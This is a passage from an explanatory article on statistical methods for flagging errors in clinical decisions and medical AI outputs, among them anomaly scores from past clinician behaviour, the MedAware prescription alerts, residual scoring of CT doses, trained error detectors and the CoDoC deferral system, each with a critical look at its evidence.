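The next step is to learn *P(y | x)*, the probability of each action given the patient's state. The researchers trained a separate support vector machine for each action. Each one finds the weighted sum of features that best separates the days when clinicians took the action from the days when they did not. That sum is not a probability, so the researchers estimated one from how often clinicians had taken the action in past cases with similar sums.

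The anomaly score of an action is the probability that clinicians would have done otherwise:

Anom(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *P(y | x)*

If clinicians gave heparin to 97% of patients in a similar state, withholding it has a probability of 0.03 and an anomaly score of 0.97. Giving it has a score of 0.03.

The method scores each action twice, against the patient's state before the action and against the state a day later, and uses the smaller score as the alert score. Suppose a patient receives no heparin on Monday, and this omission scores 0.97 against Monday morning's state. New test results arrive overnight, and clinicians would give heparin to only 60% of patients in Tuesday morning's state. The omission now scores 0.60, so the alert score is 0.60, and a threshold of 0.8 would produce no alert.

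Taking the smaller score removes alerts about decisions that new information soon makes less surprising. But the alert may then arrive as late as a day after the decision.

The method also needs clinicians to behave predictably. The researchers kept a model only if its AUC was at least 0.68, which excluded about 39% of the models. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case in which clinicians took the action above one in which they did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Where the records show no clear pattern, the method cannot identify unusual decisions.

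### How often physicians found the alerts useful

The researchers trained the models on patients treated from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006. Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, then reviewed 222 alerts. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so.

They judged 121 of the alerts useful (55%) and would have acted on 114. One useful alert concerned a patient who had taken levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital's order covered one week, and nobody renewed it when the patient stayed longer. Another alert recommended potassium for a patient in shock whose potassium was low.

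The share of useful alerts rose from 25% among those with the lowest scores to about two-thirds among those scoring 0.8 or more. Part of the rise has to do with the types of alert in each group:

| Type of alert | Useful, score of 0.8 or more | Useful, lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 51 of 70 (73%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 10 of 19 (53%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
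| Drug not ordered | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |
| All | 66 of 99 (67%) | 55 of 123 (45%) |

Alerts about missing laboratory tests were the most useful type, and they made up most of the high-scoring group but only a quarter of the rest. If both groups had contained the three types in the same proportions as the full set, the gap between them would have been about 14 percentage points instead of 22.

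Over all 222 alerts, the alert score separated useful from useless ones with an AUC of only 0.64, meaning that a useful alert scored higher than a useless one about 64% of the time. The study took only the most anomalous cases of each action and then favoured high scores among those, so the score would probably do better at separating errors from ordinary decisions, which the study left out. The same selection makes the 55% a poor guide to what a hospital would see, since the figure would change with the threshold.

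The physicians also often disagreed with each other. Two reviewers of the same alerts gave the same answer on usefulness between 59% and 80% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. Such inconsistent judgements would pull the AUC towards 0.5 even if the score were good.

The researchers used a different threshold for each action because a single threshold would have limited the review to a few actions. An alert could therefore qualify with a score as low as 0.15, which means that at one of the two times the model had given the decision a probability of 85%. Such decisions are not unusual, yet physicians found a quarter of the lowest-scoring alerts useful. Physicians may readily endorse a suggestion to run another test. The study cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group of randomly chosen decisions.

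A second evaluation used the records of 24,658 stays in intensive care. In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues limited alerts about an omitted action in proportion to how often clinicians take that action. At their setting of 5%, a drug that patients receive on 20% of days could trigger an omission alert on at most 1% of days. Sixteen physicians upheld 52% of 400 alerts, with 66% upheld for laboratory tests and 44% for drugs.

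The researchers estimated that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In a 20-patient unit, that is 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them useful. These figures cover a minority of decisions, because only 255 of the 1,297 models met the study's stricter standard for predictive performance.

Neither evaluation measured how many errors the method missed, because the physicians reviewed only decisions it had flagged. An earlier version, described in *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, found 53% of the unusual decisions about admitting patients with pneumonia to hospital, and half of its flags were right.

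### Medication alerts

MedAware, a commercial system from an Israeli company of the same name, applies the same idea to prescriptions. It learns which patients usually receive each drug and in what circumstances. It then flags prescriptions that fall far outside that pattern, such as an extreme dose or a drug that does not fit the patient's laboratory results.

Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran the software on the records of 747,985 outpatients. It raised 15,693 alerts. The researchers reviewed the charts for 300 of them and found a possible medication error in about 75%.

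A later study led by Ronen Rozenblum of Harvard Medical School, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2019), reported better results. The software raised 10,668 alerts on outpatient records, and the hospitals' existing rule-based system would not have raised 68% of them. In a random sample of 300 alerts, 92% were accurate according to the structured data in the record (coded entries such as diagnoses, doses and test results) and 79.7% were clinically valid. The researchers valued the harm potentially prevented at more than $60 per alert.

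MedCity News reported that MedAware did not help design or fund Rozenblum's study. But Rozenblum told The Jerusalem Post that the earlier study had used the same data, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. The newspaper also described the 79.7% as a share of the accurate alerts, not of the whole sample. If so, about 73% of the sampled alerts were clinically valid.

Both studies looked back at old records. One hospital ward instead connected an outlier-based system to its live prescribing for 16 months, alongside its existing alerts. The system flagged only 0.4% of medication orders. Staff considered 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, and they changed the patient's orders after 43%. There was no comparison ward, and staff would probably have made some of those changes anyway.

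On that ward, 60% of the alerts came after the drug had been dispensed, because the patient's condition had changed. A prescription can be ordinary when the doctor writes it and become unusual when a new test result arrives. The alert score from the heart-surgery study would be slow to reflect this, because it takes the smaller of two scores and the first dates from before the change. There would be no alert until staff had continued the drug for another day.

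A model of usual practice may also work less well in a different hospital. A 600-bed hospital first tested MedAware on its old records, using models refined at another medical centre. Its reviewers judged 69% of the alerts they analysed to be clinically relevant. Some false alerts arose because the models did not fit local practice, and others because of mistakes in matching the hospital's drug catalogue or transferring data. After the models were adjusted to the hospital's own records and the system was switched on, 72% of alerts were relevant and 41% led a prescriber to cancel or change an order. One author of the study had received fees from MedAware.

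A system can miss many errors even when most of its alerts are valid. In *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020) applied MedAware to 1,652,896 orders at a large Israeli hospital, and it flagged 3,738 (0.23%). Published error rates in the US and UK range from 2% to 14% of prescriptions. Even at 2%, the hospital would have had about 33,000 errors, and the flags could have caught at most about 11% of them. This comparison is rough because definitions of an error vary and the study counted only flags raised as soon as the doctor prescribed. Leviatan and colleagues accept that the system probably missed many errors.

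The study's main results give some indirect evidence that the flags correspond to errors. The system flagged 0.37% of a doctor's first five prescriptions of a given drug, but only 0.13% once the doctor had prescribed it more than 40 times. Flags were also more common when doctors were working a second or third shift in a row. Both patterns are what one would expect of real errors, although a doctor who seldom prescribes a drug may also be using it for an unusual kind of patient. MedAware partly funded the study, and one of its senior authors, Gideon Stein, co-founded the company.

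### Scoring numbers by their distance from a prediction

Many outputs are numbers, such as doses. The probability of an exact dose is not much use, because a dose can be new without being odd. A detector can instead predict the number from the facts of the case and measure how far the output is from the prediction. It then divides this distance, called the *residual*, by the size of a typical residual.

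Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, use a version of this score to check measurements that software has extracted from papers on materials science:

*s* = |*y* − *ŷ*| / (1.4826 × median residual)

Here *y* is the value being checked, *ŷ* is the prediction, and the median is of the absolute residuals. The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the residuals are normally distributed. Suppose a model recommends a dose of 70 mg, the prediction from past practice is 40 mg, and half of all past doses were within 5 mg of their predictions. The typical residual is 1.4826 × 5, or about 7.4 mg, so the recommendation scores 30 / 7.4, or about 4.

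The score uses the median because a few large errors in the records would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make real errors look normal. The prediction for a recorded case should also come from a model trained without that case, because a model trained on it could have memorised a wrong value. Manoj and colleagues also use logarithms where values span a wide range, so a misplaced decimal point produces the same shift whether the correct value is 2 or 2,000.

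Chen, Paschalidis and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of unwarranted CT radiation exposure from patient and imaging protocol meta-data*, applied residual scoring to the radiation doses of 88,566 CT scans at an academic medical centre. Heavier patients need more radiation, so a high dose is not necessarily an error. Their model predicted each dose from the patient's characteristics and the scan settings, using a regression method robust to outliers in the training data. It flagged the 1% of scans whose residuals exceeded three standard deviations.

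A radiologist who did not know the model's verdicts reviewed 100 scans it had flagged and 100 it had passed, and found abnormal doses in 84 of the flagged scans and 8 of the others. Chen and colleagues report from this that the method detects 91% of abnormal doses (84 of 92). But flagged scans made up half of the reviewed sample and only 1% of all scans. If 8% of the unflagged scans in the full set had abnormal doses, the model caught about 740 abnormal doses and missed about 7,000, a detection rate of roughly 10%. Even if the share were 4%, it would have caught fewer than a fifth.

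The choice of predictors can also hide errors. The model's strongest predictor was the X-ray tube current, one of the settings that determine the dose. If staff set the current too high, the actual and predicted doses both rise, and the residual may stay small. A detector meant to catch bad decisions should predict from facts about the case, such as the patient's weight and the reason for the scan. If it also uses parts of the decision, an error in one part may make the rest look normal.

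### Checking a model's recommendation

The hospital studies scored decisions made by people. To check a primary model in the same way, a detector would still learn *P(y | x)* from clinicians' past decisions, but would score the model's output, *f(x)*, instead of a clinician's action. The score would be 1 − *P*(*f(x)* | *x*), the probability that clinicians would not have done what the model recommends.

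The formula barely changes when it scores a model's outputs, but the evidence from clinicians' decisions doesn't apply. The expired levothyroxine order was a lapse of attention, and the heart-surgery study's 55% depends on how often clinicians make such lapses. A model's errors have other causes. It may recommend something no clinician would consider, which this check should catch easily, or it may reproduce a bad habit from its training data, which the check would probably miss.

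The usefulness of the check therefore depends heavily on how the developers built the primary model. If they trained it on the hospital's own records to recommend whatever clinicians most often do, and the detector learned from the same records, the detector would give nearly every recommendation the lowest score available, because both would be making the same prediction. The check is more useful if the primary model works from something else, such as published guidelines, predicted outcomes or the text of a patient's notes.

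A hospital would also want to check a recommendation before anyone acts on it. There would be no next-day state to compare it with yet, so the detector would have only the first of the two anomaly scores. In the heparin example, it would raise an alert on Monday at 0.97, and the overnight results that would have cancelled it would come too late. The shares of useful alerts in the heart-surgery study apply to the combined score, and the first score alone would probably produce more false alarms.

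Once clinicians start following the model, their decisions enter the record, and a detector retrained on that record will gradually treat the model's recommendations as usual practice. A bad recommendation that many clinicians accepted would no longer look unusual. The hospital could avoid this by training the detector only on decisions from before the model arrived, or on decisions that clinicians made without seeing its advice, but those records would slowly go out of date.

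The work on materials science also checks software output, but not against expert decisions. Manoj and colleagues used a large language model to extract measurements from published papers and an automated gate to reject suspect values. Of the 112 values that the gate accepted from three benchmark papers, 30 were defective. Further checks that needed no reference answers caught 21 of these, mostly by applying rules of crystal symmetry, which make certain values impossible. A statistical score can complement such rules, but it cannot identify a value as impossible if the data contain enough similar mistakes.

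### Unusual outputs that are right and usual ones that are wrong

Some decisions look unusual only because the detector lacks a relevant fact. One false alert in the heart-surgery study recommended heparin for a patient two days after an operation, when most patients would receive it. This patient was returning to surgery because of persistent bleeding, and heparin makes bleeding worse. The reason appeared only in the free-text progress notes, which the detector did not use. Missing facts may also partly explain why, in Rozenblum's study, 92% of alerts fitted the structured data but a smaller share were clinically valid.

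The same gap in the data can also hide a model's errors. Suppose the primary model also sees only the structured data and recommends heparin for the bleeding patient. Clinicians gave heparin to nearly all patients whose structured data looked like this, so the recommendation gets a low anomaly score and no flag. The detector misses the error, which is more dangerous than the false alarm it raised when checking a clinician who had read the note. A detector that could read the notes would help in both situations.

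In other cases the facts are in the record but the detector groups the wrong patients together. Another false alert recommended stopping warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, when a blood test showed a strong effect. The patient had just received a mechanical heart valve and was switching from heparin to warfarin. The test result was high, but still not high enough for a patient with that kind of valve. Hauskrecht and colleagues attribute such errors to the method's inability to follow treatments that unfold over several days.

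Legitimate alternatives also cause false alarms. If clinicians divide their choices equally among five suitable antibiotics, each has a probability of 0.20 and an anomaly score of 0.80. A clearly wrong drug might score 0.99, but a threshold of 0.75 would flag the five suitable drugs as well. The heart-surgery models made this worse by treating each drug separately, so a patient who received a substitute could trigger an alert for the absence of the usual drug. One remedy is to score the class of drug first and the particular drug second, so that an uncommon choice within a suitable class gets a low score at the first step.

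A harder problem arises when the unusual choice is the better one. Suppose a trial shows a new drug to be superior, but only 2% of similar patients in the record received it, while 90% received the old one. Recommending the new drug scores 0.98 and recommending the old one scores 0.10, so the detector treats the better recommendation as the likelier error. This matters most for models built to improve on current practice, because their most valuable recommendations are the ones that differ from it. Hauskrecht and colleagues note that a hospital can keep updating the detector as practice changes. But updating helps only after clinicians have adopted the better treatment, so the detector will still flag it when advice to use it would do the most good.

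In the reverse case, a common practice is wrong. If clinicians continue a drug for too long in 95% of cases, a recommendation to continue it scores 0.05 and passes. The same could happen with numerical values, such as the radiation doses in the CT study. Hospitals set the protocol for each type of scan in advance, and the type of protocol was among the variables available to Chen and colleagues' model. If one protocol used too much radiation for everyone, the model could learn to predict the high dose and so fail to flag it. The method is therefore better suited to finding scans that depart from their protocol than to finding faulty protocols, although Chen and colleagues suggest that committees use it to uncover systemic problems.

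Statistical methods that resist outliers do not solve this, because they assume that errors are a minority. Manoj and colleagues similarly argue that once a wrong value has spread from paper to paper and is in the majority, no purely statistical check can distinguish it from the truth. The check has to use something from outside the record, such as a law of physics in their field, or a clinical guideline or data on patient outcomes in medicine.

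A high anomaly score is a better reason to have a person review an output than to block or replace it automatically. The reviewer also needs to know what the score is based on. A message such as "Clinicians gave this drug to 2% of similar patients" is more useful than "Possible error" because a doctor can weigh it against a recent trial or a note in the file.

### Unusual patients and unusual decisions

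A detector can also flag cases whose inputs differ from the primary model's training data. This requires neither a record of expert decisions nor the model's output.

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann et al., 2026) describes such a check in FlowXAI, a system that helps diagnose a group of blood cancers. The input comes from flow cytometry, which measures marker proteins on tens of thousands of individual cells in a blood sample. For every pair of markers, the check divides a plot of the cells into nine tiles and records the share of cells in each. Eleven markers form 55 pairs, giving 495 tiles. The check compares these shares with the typical profile across all samples and combines the differences into a single "strangeness" value. It flags a sample whose value is unusually high or low.

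Experts inspected 100 randomly chosen flagged samples and found that 96 had technical or biological alterations that would impair a reliable diagnosis. But a flag was weak evidence that FlowXAI's diagnosis was wrong. The check flagged 121 of 638 samples from a second laboratory. FlowXAI rates its own diagnoses as confident, probable or challenging, according to how far its internal rule-based modules agree. When telling lymphoma from healthy blood, it was right in 98% of confident cases and 90% of probable ones among the flagged samples, compared with 99% and 89% among the unflagged samples.

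Within those two categories, a sample flagged as unusual was about as likely to receive a correct diagnosis as an unflagged one. Flagged samples might still have been misdiagnosed more often overall if a larger share of them fell into the "challenging" category, where only 69% of unflagged samples received a correct diagnosis. Thrun and colleagues caution that the check does not show whether a flagged sample reflects a laboratory fault, natural variation or a type of lymphoma that is rare in the reference data. They recommend that laboratories have an expert review flagged samples instead of excluding them automatically.

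Even deciding which inputs are unusual can be difficult. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) studied normalizing flows, a type of model that estimates how probable an image is. A model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing. The paper found that the model had learned how neighbouring pixels relate to one another, which is much the same in many kinds of image, but little about what the pictures showed.

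An input check and a conditional score therefore catch different problems. Only the conditional score should catch a recommendation of penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. A badly prepared blood sample might lead to a common diagnosis that the conditional score doesn't flag, but an input check could still show that the sample was unfit to use.

The input check can also show when the conditional score is unreliable. The estimate of *P(y | x)* comes from similar past patients, and a very unusual patient may have almost none. The detector will still produce a score, but one based on patients who differ in ways that may matter. The hospital would then do better to tell the doctor that its records contain no good comparison than to report that the recommendation looks normal or abnormal.

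## Training a second model to predict where the first will be wrong

A record of clinicians' decisions contains no examples of the primary model's errors, so a detector built from it can only flag unusual outputs. Developers who can compare the model's outputs with experts' assessments of the same cases can train a detector on the model's actual errors.

### How developers train an error detector

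*How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, by Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, describes the procedure. Developers train the primary model on one set of cases, then run it on a separate set. They label each output as a match or a divergence, depending on whether it agrees with the correct answer, which is often an expert's. They then train a second model, the detector, to predict that label from the case, the primary model's output and, where available, its internal values. On a new case, the detector estimates the probability of a divergence, *P(f(x) ≠ e(x))*, and flags the output if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

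The second set has to be separate because a model makes unusually few errors on the cases it learned from. It also has to be large, and the more accurate the primary model is, the larger it has to be. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in 1,000 new cases, and those 50 must include examples of every kind of error that the detector should recognise.

A detector trained on a single expert's labels can learn to predict that expert's errors instead of the model's. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the expert was wrong in 95 of the 140 disagreements, so a detector trained on those disagreements would mostly learn where the expert makes mistakes. Using labels from several experts, or confirmed outcomes such as biopsy results, reduces this problem.

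The detector can be a language model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one to predict whether a named model will answer a given question correctly. Each training example ends with the true verdict, "yes" or "no". In one version, the detector sees the question but not the model's answer, so it can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong but cannot detect a strange answer to an easy question.

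Detectors are often only moderately accurate. Johnsen and colleagues tested one on a model that predicts heart disease and is right for 85% of patients. The detector flagged 30 patients, 13% of the test set, and its decisions about whether to flag were right 87% of the time. A detector that never flagged anyone would have been right 85% of the time. Judging from the published figures, about 17 of the 30 flags were on real errors, and the detector missed about as many errors as it caught. The detector computed its score from the model's own output probabilities, and only the threshold came from training.

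### What a model's own confidence leaves out

An alternative to training a detector is to use the primary model's own confidence. For an image classifier, this is usually the highest probability it assigns to any category. The model already produces this score, and using it requires no expert labels, but it can miss some errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that the score responds to only some of the features the model computes from an image. An image can be unlike anything in the training data in its other features and barely change the score.

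Language models add a further difficulty because they produce an answer in pieces. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that generated a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", in five pieces. The first piece, "Ant", had a low probability, but the pieces after it had high ones. The average was therefore 0.754, which looks like fair confidence in the diagnosis. Sampling several answers and counting how often they agree has a different weakness, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

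A user can also ask the model to state its confidence. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight models whether slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. On scans from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold selected answers with an error rate of 5% or less for any model, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. One of the stronger models, Gemma-4-12B, gave an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one.

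A trained detector could do better because it learns from examples of the model's errors. If the model is often confident but wrong about blurred scans, for instance, the detector can learn to flag its confident answers about them.

### Predicting when doctors will disagree

In an early version of this idea, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) predicted disagreement between doctors to find patients who would benefit from a second opinion. Their paper, *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced), and patients with grade 3 or higher need to see a specialist. Most images had been graded one to three times. For more than 20% of the images, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient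 needed a specialist.

The researchers measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image will differ:

*U* = 1 − Σ *p*ₗ²

Here *p*ₗ is the share of doctors who chose grade *l*. *U* is 0 if all the doctors agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two grades.

There are two ways to predict *U* for a new image. The indirect way is to train a classifier to predict the distribution of grades and then calculate *U* from its output. The direct way is to calculate *U* for each training image from the doctors' actual grades, and train a model to predict from the image whether *U* is high or low.

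The direct method has a theoretical advantage when doctors have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose that two equally large groups of patients have identical-looking retinas. Because of their histories, every doctor gives the first group grade 2 and the second group grade 3, so no two doctors disagree about a patient. A classifier given only the image will correctly predict a 50% chance of each grade, and the indirect method will turn this into a disagreement score of 0.5, the highest possible with two grades. The direct method is trained on the doctors' disagreement, which is always 0 for these images, so it predicts 0.

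In general, the direct method estimates the average of *U* over the information hidden from the model, while the indirect method averages the grade probabilities first and then calculates *U*. Because *U* is concave, the indirect score is never lower than the direct one, by Jensen's inequality. The difference is the variance that the hidden information causes in each grade's probability, summed over the grades. In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is the whole indirect score.

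In practice, the advantage was small. The direct method predicted high disagreement with an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best indirect model. Hidden information is not the only reason for the advantage. Raghu and colleagues blurred photographs of house numbers and gave blurrier ones noisier labels, so that nothing relevant was hidden from the model. The direct method still scored 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the indirect method.

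A second test used a smaller set of retinal images with more reliable grades. Most had more than ten individual grades, mainly from specialists, and three doctors had also discussed each image and agreed on a final grade. The researchers checked whether the models could predict when the majority of the individual grades would differ from the agreed one. The direct models had AUCs of up to 0.81 and the indirect ones up to 0.79. The researchers also used the models to rank the images by how far the individual grades were from the agreed grade. The direct models did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the indirect models about as well as one based on four.

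Neither test measured whether a diagnostic model's answer was wrong. The paper shows two images that both received an agreed grade of 1. All the doctors had initially given the first image that grade, but their grades for the second varied widely. A diagnostic model that graded both images 1 would be right both times, and a flag on the second would be a false alarm. If the model instead gave the first image grade 4, any of the doctors would probably spot the error, but the predicted disagreement would still be low because it depends only on the image, so the error would not be flagged.

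### Combining expert disagreement with the model's uncertainty

*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues, 2026) uses expert disagreement as one of two components of a score for flagging the model's errors. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself, such as a smudged image, and remains however much training data the model has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and shrinks as it trains on more cases of the relevant kind.

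To estimate ignorance, the researchers train several copies of the primary model on the ordinary labels, each from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree on familiar kinds of case and to differ on unfamiliar ones. To estimate ambiguity, they make a second set of copies and train these further on "soft" labels, which are usually the average of several experts' votes. If the votes for a positive answer average 0.7, the copies learn to output 0.7 instead of 1. For a yes/no question, the two estimates are:

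ignorance = (1/*K*) Σ (*p*ₖ − *p̄*)²

ambiguity = (1/*K*) Σ *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ)

Here *K* is the number of copies in each set, *p*ₖ is the probability of "yes" from copy *k* of the first set, *p̄* is the average of those probabilities, and *q*ₖ is the probability from copy *k* of the second set. The score is the sum of the two estimates, and no expert has to look at the new case to compute it. If three copies in the first set give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, ignorance is about 0.11. If the second set predicts that experts would be evenly split, ambiguity is 0.25, and the score is 0.36. If it predicts that 98% of experts would say "yes", ambiguity is 0.02, and the score falls to 0.13.

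The researchers tested the method on four tasks. One was to recognise clumping in images of blood samples, which reveals a person's blood type. Another was to answer multiple-choice questions about medical research. For these two tasks, they measured how well each score separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones:

| Score | AUC, blood images | AUC, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a single model | 0.889 | 0.693 |
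| Several copies, ordinary labels only | 0.900 | 0.709 |
| Several copies, with predicted expert votes | 0.942 | 0.732 |
| Several copies, with experts' actual votes on the case | 0.942 | 0.818 |

On the blood images, where six experts had voted on each image, the predicted votes were as useful as real ones. On the medical questions, they helped only modestly. There were only two experts and 450 training questions, and the models trained to predict the experts' votes were right just 72% of the time. The AUC was much higher with actual votes, which suggests that expert disagreement was informative but that the models had not learned to predict it well.

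The other two tasks were to outline nodules in lung scans and parts of the optic nerve in photographs of the eye. The researchers discarded the most uncertain pixels in each image and measured how far the accuracy of the remaining outline fell short of the best possible. Using predicted expert votes in the formula reduced this shortfall by 7% for the lung scans and 49% for the eye photographs, compared with using ordinary labels only. The paper describes the 49% as an improvement over the second-best method, but on the eye photographs the ignorance estimate alone had done better than the formula with ordinary labels, and the reduction compared with that estimate was 34%.

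The researchers also varied the weights of ambiguity and ignorance in the score. On the blood images, ambiguity alone did almost as well as the full score and nearly twice as well as ignorance alone, so the model's errors fell mainly on images that experts found ambiguous. On the eye photographs, ambiguity alone did much worse than ignorance alone, and the combination was better than either. Expert disagreement therefore predicts a model's errors better on some tasks than on others.

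The experts' accuracy mattered more than their number. When the researchers used the experts' votes on the blood images directly, the three most accurate experts gave the best result, and all six did only slightly better than the single most accurate one. The researchers tried a version that needs less computation because it trains one set of copies on both kinds of label. Giving a person the most uncertain 20% of blood images reduced the error rate on the rest from 3.43% to 0.41%.

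Khalin and colleagues tested the method only on existing datasets and call for studies in clinical use. The method also requires training several copies of the primary model, which a hospital cannot do with a closed commercial product. A hospital could still train a model to predict expert disagreement, but the results on eye photographs show that this can reveal little on its own.

### Choosing between the model and the clinician

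Even with a reliable warning that the model may be wrong, deciding whether to defer to a clinician requires comparing the two, because the clinician may be no better on the same case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that uses this comparison to choose between accepting a diagnostic AI's output and deferring to a clinician, who then reads the scan without AI.

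CoDoC learns from past cases with the AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed outcome, such as a biopsy result. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the score. If clinicians did better on scans that scored around 0.4, for example, CoDoC defers new scans with similar scores to a clinician. Developers can adjust how heavily it weighs missed disease against false alarms. Because it uses confirmed outcomes, it does not treat the clinician's opinion as the truth. It needs only the score from the AI, so it can work with a closed product.

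Confirmed cancers are rare in screening, so the estimates at any one score can be based on very few cases. CoDoC smooths them by also using cases with nearby scores. With plenty of data, this gave almost the same results as a simple search for the best thresholds, but with little data it did better.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. With CoDoC deferring some cases to this process, specificity (the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, and at least as many cancers were found. The number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. At a US hospital, with a different AI, specificity rose from 84.5% for a single radiologist to 90.9%, and the share of cancers found did not change. However, that test set contained only about 30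 cancers.

The researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved the specificity of three products by 1.7 to 5 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it did not significantly improve the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC to defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score and trained it on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the products alone. Radiologists may still have been right about some of the cases that these products got wrong, but CoDoC could not identify those cases from the confidence score.

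All of these tests used clinicians' past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) said the work concerned a "hypothetical medical setting". Radiologists who receive only the deferred scans might read them differently. Their accuracy may also change after CoDoC has learned when to rely on them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies this second problem with chest X-rays and a simulated expert whose accuracy varies over a five-day week.

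CoDoC gives the clinician no information about a deferred case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose "guided deferral", in which a language model also gives the clinician its prediction for a deferred case, with the main reason for and against it. Their model reads reports of spinal MRI scans and predicts whether the spinal canal or nearby passages have narrowed. The model's answer includes a probability, and a small classifier calculates another from the model's internal values. The system defers a case if the probability is close to 0.5. The calculated probability worked better than the one in the answer for choosing which cases to defer, and the average of the two gave the most accurate predictions.

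In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical training, none of them a spine specialist, judged the 30 cases the system was least certain about. They saw the model's guidance only if their first answer differed from the model's, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. But the study had no comparison group that was told only that their answer differed from the model's, so it can't show how much the reasons in the guidance contributed. Participants also received no guidance when they and the model made the same mistake.

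### Whether trained detectors beat plain confidence

An extra detector is worth adding only if it catches more errors than the model's own confidence does, and many have failed to. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared a wide range of methods for image classifiers, including detectors with a learned score, and the plain confidence score performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found the confidence score similarly hard to beat on medical images. In that benchmark, methods that were good at recognising unfamiliar images or producing accurate probabilities were not reliably good at catching errors.

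More recent results are similar. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined confidence with a measure of how far an image's internal features lay from those of known examples, and the resulting score detected errors less well than confidence alone. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* tested a purpose-built "trust gate", which combined confidence with two other measures, on predictions about intensive care patients. In all six scenarios, the gate made the same decisions as a rule that deferred the least confident predictions.

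Shin and Kim's explanation is that many added signals measure how clearly an image belongs to one category instead of another, which the confidence score already reflects. Their method looks for unusual features that the confidence score misses, and it helped most where that score was poor. Developers can therefore roughly estimate how much a second signal might help by measuring how well confidence alone separates right answers from wrong ones.

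For language models, detectors that use the model's internal values have done somewhat better. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise wrong answers to medical exam questions. The probes' AUCs were 0.06 to 0.11 higher than those of two common measures of uncertainty, but the probes were no better than asking the language model whether the answer was correct and using its probability of "yes" as the score. The researchers supplied the wrong answers, so the study did not test whether the probes could catch the model's own errors.

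How a detector uses a probe can matter as much as the probe itself. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a language model links the wrong items in its input. A score based on whether the probe's answer disagreed with the model's had an AUC 0.079 higher than the model's confidence. The same probe's confidence, without a comparison of the answers, had an AUC only 0.003 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the disagreement score was not clearly better than entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

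Khalin and colleagues' score using predicted expert votes beat every standard method they tried on the blood images and the medical questions. A plausible reason is that the votes supplied information the primary model did not have, whereas many of the unsuccessful methods only reprocessed what the model had already computed.

### New hospitals, new patients and new kinds of error

A detector learns from the errors that the primary model made on particular patients. Those errors may change when the model is used in a new setting, so the detector's training is least relevant where it is most needed. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models that predict when intensive care patients will deteriorate, found that they tended to perform worse at new hospitals, often by a wide margin. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert,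 Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) identifies changes in the data, such as those between hospitals, as a major source of failures in image classification.

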